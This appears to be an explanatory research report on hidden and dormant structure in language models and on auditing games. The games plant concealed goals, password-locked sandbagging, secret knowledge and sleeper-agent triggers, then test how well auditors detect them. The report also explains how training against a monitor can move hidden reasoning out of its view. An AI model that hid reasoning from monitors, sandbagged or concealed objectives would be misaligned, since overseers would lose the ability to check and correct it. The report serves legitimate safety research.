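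Parts left over from earlier in training can still affect a network's output. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* gives the example of attention heads that specialise in grammar early in training. The model may later develop a better method, but other parts may have come to depend on those heads, some of them only because they cancel the noise the heads produce. Removing the heads would then do damage, even though the model no longer needs them for grammar.

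Other structure may be useful only on rare training data. A pattern that occurs once in a million tokens appears about four times in a batch of 4 million, so a component that handles it regularly gets a gradient. But it could easily stay dormant through an evaluation of a few thousand prompts, as the earlier calculation for rare triggers shows.

Useful computation also has by-products. An attention head might copy 128 numbers from one token to another when later layers need only a few of them. Training maintains the head because those few are useful, and the rest are copied too. By-products are the most important exception for anyone worried about complex unread activity, because they can be as complicated as the computation that produces them. But training shapes that computation only for its useful results. Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* compares such side effects to junk DNA.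 Massive activations may not be by-products of this kind if, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue, training keeps later layers from reading them.

Some idle structure exists before training. Random initial weights can leave a unit inactive or with almost no effect on later layers, and Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the number of dead neurons depends strongly on how large those weights are. Such a unit combines its inputs arbitrarily, so it is unlikely to contain a working mechanism. Someone can also insert a component on purpose, and the gradient argument does not cover weights that a person edits after training.

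### How many neurons are idle

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that almost all silent neurons were in the first half of each network, and that larger models had more of them. The models it studied, Meta's OPT family, use ReLU. Most newer models use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as silent.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted a neuron in such a model as dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data. They checked only the first, middle and last layers. Dewulf and colleagues required both unusually small activations and very small training updates. The table combines the three sets of counts.

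| Model | Part examined | Neurons counted as dead |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | Some early layers | Over 70% |
| OPT-6.7B | First layer | 23.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | Middle and last layers | 0.1–0.2% |
| Phi-2 | First layer | 21.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | First, middle and last layers | 0.05% or less |
| Laguna-XS.2 | First layer | 28.6% |
| Rnj-1 | All layers | 1.1% |

The variation suggests that dead neurons are an accidental result of how engineers build and train a model. Dewulf and colleagues traced many of them to Muon, a popular optimizer. Under Muon, a neuron with small gradients can keep getting small updates, so it contributes little and its gradients stay small. In their own training runs, a version of Muon that gave all neurons equal-sized updates left no dead neurons.

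In Rnj-1, 99.8% of the neurons that were dead on one kind of text were also dead on the other three, which included code and mathematics. This makes it less likely that these neurons respond only to a subject the researchers left out, but they might still respond to a very rare input.

Engineers sometimes want idle neurons because a computer can skip them. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on activations during training. At the recommended setting, more than 30% of neurons were inactive for a whole step of about a million tokens, which is a much looser standard than never firing.

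### Why a removable part may not be inert

Whether an attention head counts as inactive depends partly on whether the definition covers one input or every input. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could set the outputs of 12% of the heads to zero and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. But they chose the heads separately for each input, usually by how small their outputs were. A head that is idle on one question may be needed for the next, so the result doesn't mean that 12% of heads are permanently useless. They also cite earlier work on a Llama-2-7B head whose importance depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub.

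A network's answers can change a lot while its accuracy score barely moves. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so one percentage point is a net change of about 140 correct answers. Gains and losses cancel in that figure, and it leaves out shifts in probability that don't change the chosen answer. A component is inert only if it leaves every probability unchanged on every input.

Whole layers can also look dispensable until the model is tested on a harder task. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then retrained the pruned models on answers the originals had written. One Llama model kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write out an answer, such as mathematics and coding. On school mathematics problems, the pruned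 Llama scored 0.9%. Training on similar problems raised that to 51.5%, still below the original's 79.3%.

When layers were removed one at a time, the loss of some early layers in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama made little difference. Removing others badly damaged arithmetic or bracket matching in code but left summaries about as good as before, so someone who tested only summarisation would have called those layers redundant. Even if a model can be retrained to do without a layer, that layer may have been useful before its removal.

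### Processes that persist because they are useful

Some people expect hidden processes to survive for the opposite reason, that they help the system perform. In *Secret*, the blogger tsvibt argues that training selects parts for their ability and that other parts come to rely on them. As long as such a part does its job, it has room to pursue other ends. Dangerous thoughts are often useful, so if developers train a model not to show them, the thinking may move to places they can't see. On this view, even a monitor that catches 99% of such thoughts is not good enough.

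The gradient argument applies only to components that affect nothing, so it doesn't rule out a process that persists by being useful. Such a process has to improve the output on at least some training inputs, but that trace may look like ordinary competence. An investigator could remove the process, see the model get worse at chemistry, and still not know what else the process does. The process might also behave differently on inputs unlike any in the training data.

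Training against a monitor adds the monitor's reading to the loss, so even activity that later layers ignore gets a gradient, as the autoencoder's silent features did from their second loss. Training could lower the reading by weakening the monitored process or by moving it into directions that the monitor doesn't read. If the process helps the model do its task, only moving it keeps that benefit.

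## Searches for components that researchers have hidden on purpose

Nobody has a list of the hidden components in an ordinary network, so researchers can't easily tell whether a search that finds nothing has missed something. They therefore hide components in models on purpose and count how often other researchers find them.

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model with a concealed goal, fact or trigger. A blue team then searches for it without knowing what the red team did, with a fixed level of access and often a time limit. The organisers know what was hidden, so they can count the misses. They can also count false alarms if some of the models contain nothing hidden.

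### One hidden goal and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it with a similar recipe in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to avoid admitting it. The rebuilt model also exploited flaws that it had only seen described in the documents, so it had learned more than the specific behaviours it had practised.

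Four human teams investigated the original model, and three found the hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One audit used a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own activations and the invented documents. Behavioural methods also gave clues. Investigators found something about the reward-model flaws in 1.2% of samples when they had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text about "the assistant". At the 1.2% rate, a hundred samples have a 70% chance of including at least one clue, which someone must still recognise.

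Four teams and one model are not much evidence. If each team had a 50% chance of success, at least three of the four would succeed 31% of the time. The game also included no model with nothing hidden in it, so it can't show how often the teams would have reported a false positive.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers replayed the game with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data won 13% of the time. Agents often fixed on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning, as chat alone was not enough. The researchers had also developed the agents on this game, so the rates may not carry over to other models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later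 found that agents with their activation-to-text tool could successfully audit a deliberately misaligned model even without its training data.

Both sampling methods almost never revealed the goal in the rebuilt model. A general-purpose sparse autoencoder had a feature that became active when the model exploited the flaws, but in the original Llama model this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the goal.

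### A game with innocent models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included models with nothing hidden, and the searchers did much worse. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. The red team made two models that did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three that did not sandbag. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging.

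| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, has extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to report at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and at most 50% for each innocent model.

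The model Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, including the mistakes, so its transcripts looked normal. Probes trained to separate honest from dishonest statements gave better evidence, with higher scores on Cedar across many tests. But double negatives also triggered them in another model, Baobab, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

Training worked better. The team fine-tuned models on one correct answer to a test and measured how much their scores improved. Cedar's score rose sharply where it had been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. But Baobab, which wasn't sandbagging, also improved by 10 percentage points on a hard science test, so an improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on the test where Oak sandbagged, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35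 points.

Yew contained a real inert component. The red team had taken a small Llama model and inserted layers that pass their input on unchanged, which made the model look bigger than it was. The blue team's task did not include finding those layers. The team suspected Yew because it performed worse than they expected.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, to compare search tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it. They then trained all of them not to confess to it, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools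 and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. The three best tools needed no access to the target's internals. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, such as fragments of plain text for the target to continue. The average benefit of five tools that did use internals depended on how the target had been trained.

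| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Misleading information can lower an agent's success rate. One internal tool pushed the target model's activations towards honesty, and the target then often admitted to faults it didn't have. Agents followed these false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. Agents also sometimes had good evidence but didn't use it. One target cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for hard-coding.

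Internal tools helped with some behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, though two behavioural tools reached 15. No internal tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Having the model write the user's messages revealed this behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

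These figures measure misses but not false alarms, since every target had a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that auditors trained with simple rewards for finding problems learned to manufacture alarming results. They had to train with innocent models as well to keep false alarms rare. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a better result: a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of two innocent ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide.

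### Secrets that a model uses but denies knowing

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Some gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Others followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but would not reveal what it was. A third group answered as if the user were a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller auditor model was told what kind of secret to look for and tried to guess it.

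When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the best methods again needed no access to the model's internals. One supplied the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and another had the model continue the user's side of the conversation. Both had success rates above 90% for the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but worked less well for the secret words.

Internal tools also generally helped, but less. They included sparse autoencoders and a method that applies the model's final matrix to a middle layer to read likely tokens. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no sign of it. In this report's terms, the component that carries the secret is dormant on that input. On ordinary questions, where the model does use its secret, the tools clearly improved the auditor's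 guesses in most settings.

As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, which had no added secrets. The results didn't help the auditor, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools' output could also be misleading, as when one tool sometimes returned words associated with both genders.

For an earlier draft of the paper, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated chat. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the internal tools unrealistically effective on the secret words. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat as material about the secret.

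### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An investigator can measure this kind of bias by comparing the model with a copy from before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). A single network gives no reference for what its activations should be. With both versions, the investigator can run the same text through each and subtract:

difference = activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning

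Suppose three units have average activations of 5.0, 3.0 and 8.2 after fine-tuning. These numbers don't look odd on their own, but if the averages before fine-tuning were 5.0, 3.0 and 8.0, the difference is (0, 0, 0.2), which shows that training affected the third unit.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects with those of the original models. They averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens over 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They then checked which tokens the averages corresponded to, and added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate their effect. With the averages added, a model trained on false baking advice gave a method for baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The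 comparison also revealed that one model had learned a preference for cats, although its training data contained only sequences of numbers.

An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the models' internals identified it for 39%. When graded on details, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, and the second did so on 1%.

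Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. When every training example has the same subject, a model can do slightly better by always leaning towards that subject, even on text about something else. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carries the traces with the original model's. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their training data and, in two of three cases, better on ordinary text.

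Mixing unrelated text into the training weakened the traces. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten on the subject weakened them greatly, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 points out of 5. The models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because there was less to find. Broad chat training left few or no detectable traces.

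An investigator may not have the original model to compare with the suspect model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) make a substitute by training a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the substitute doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. If the two models' activations differ greatly on some other prompt, that prompt may be close to the trigger.

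One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. On such prompts, the mismatch was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts, while on prompts that nearly fit the trigger it was about 4 above. The researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts by mismatch and scored how close the relevant groups came to the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one just under 0.2. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78, but a model triggered by a fixed tag scored 0.40. The method needs test prompts that resemble the trigger, and the researchers had specified a few such groups by hand.

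Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning doesn't reveal a component that stays dormant on the inputs tested. Suppose fine-tuning had added unit E to the six-unit network and changed nothing else. On inputs below 0.99, the comparison would show no difference. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones would reveal the unit, but in a language model, an added component could be hard to pick out among millions of changed weights.

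### Probes for planted triggers and deception

Researchers can also use probes to look for planted behaviour while a model is running. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One such model, described by Barez and colleagues, behaved harmfully when the year was 2024 but not when it was 2023. Anthropic had trained the probes only on generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no". Their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was still more than 99%.

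Auditors can use these probes without knowing the trigger, but the probes can detect the behaviour only when the trigger is present. An auditor whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would see no warning. The probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for certifying it beforehand. The LessWrong post *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports a later paper's claim that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception.

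A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification in records of AI agents at work, and its AUROC was 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. When the threshold allowed 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Even at that lower rate, a service with a million neutral turns a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily.

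Some tools look for the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches for training examples the model memorised when someone planted the trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would also raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the scanner on a trigger they had planted.

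Detection can also weaken when someone trains a model against the detector. Taylor and colleagues did not let their red team do this with detectors that read a model's internals.

### What the planted components can stand for

A planted behaviour has to affect the output on some input, because otherwise the red team couldn't show that it was there. Taylor and colleagues, for example, required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password. The success rates of these searches therefore don't measure how well any method finds components that never affect the output.

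These searches also provide little evidence about components that form over a full training run, because most of the researchers planted behaviours by brief fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this may make their AuditBench models easier to audit than models whose behaviours emerge more gradually. Cywiński and colleagues likewise expect secrets that arise naturally to be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues, however, point out that direct training may produce sandbagging that is harder to detect than the accidental kind, because their models did not have to work out in writing how to underperform, and such reasoning could reveal the sandbagging.

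Triggers planted during pre-training, the first stage of a language model's training, are a closer comparison. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied harmless triggers that make a model switch languages. Some of the attention heads that responded to the triggers also handled ordinary French or German. A search for parts with no normal function would miss these heads.

None of these experiments used the cryptographic methods that can make a planted behaviour undetectable by any efficient test. Even so, in the first phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team named Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. The team had Cedar's weights and 160 person-hours for five models.
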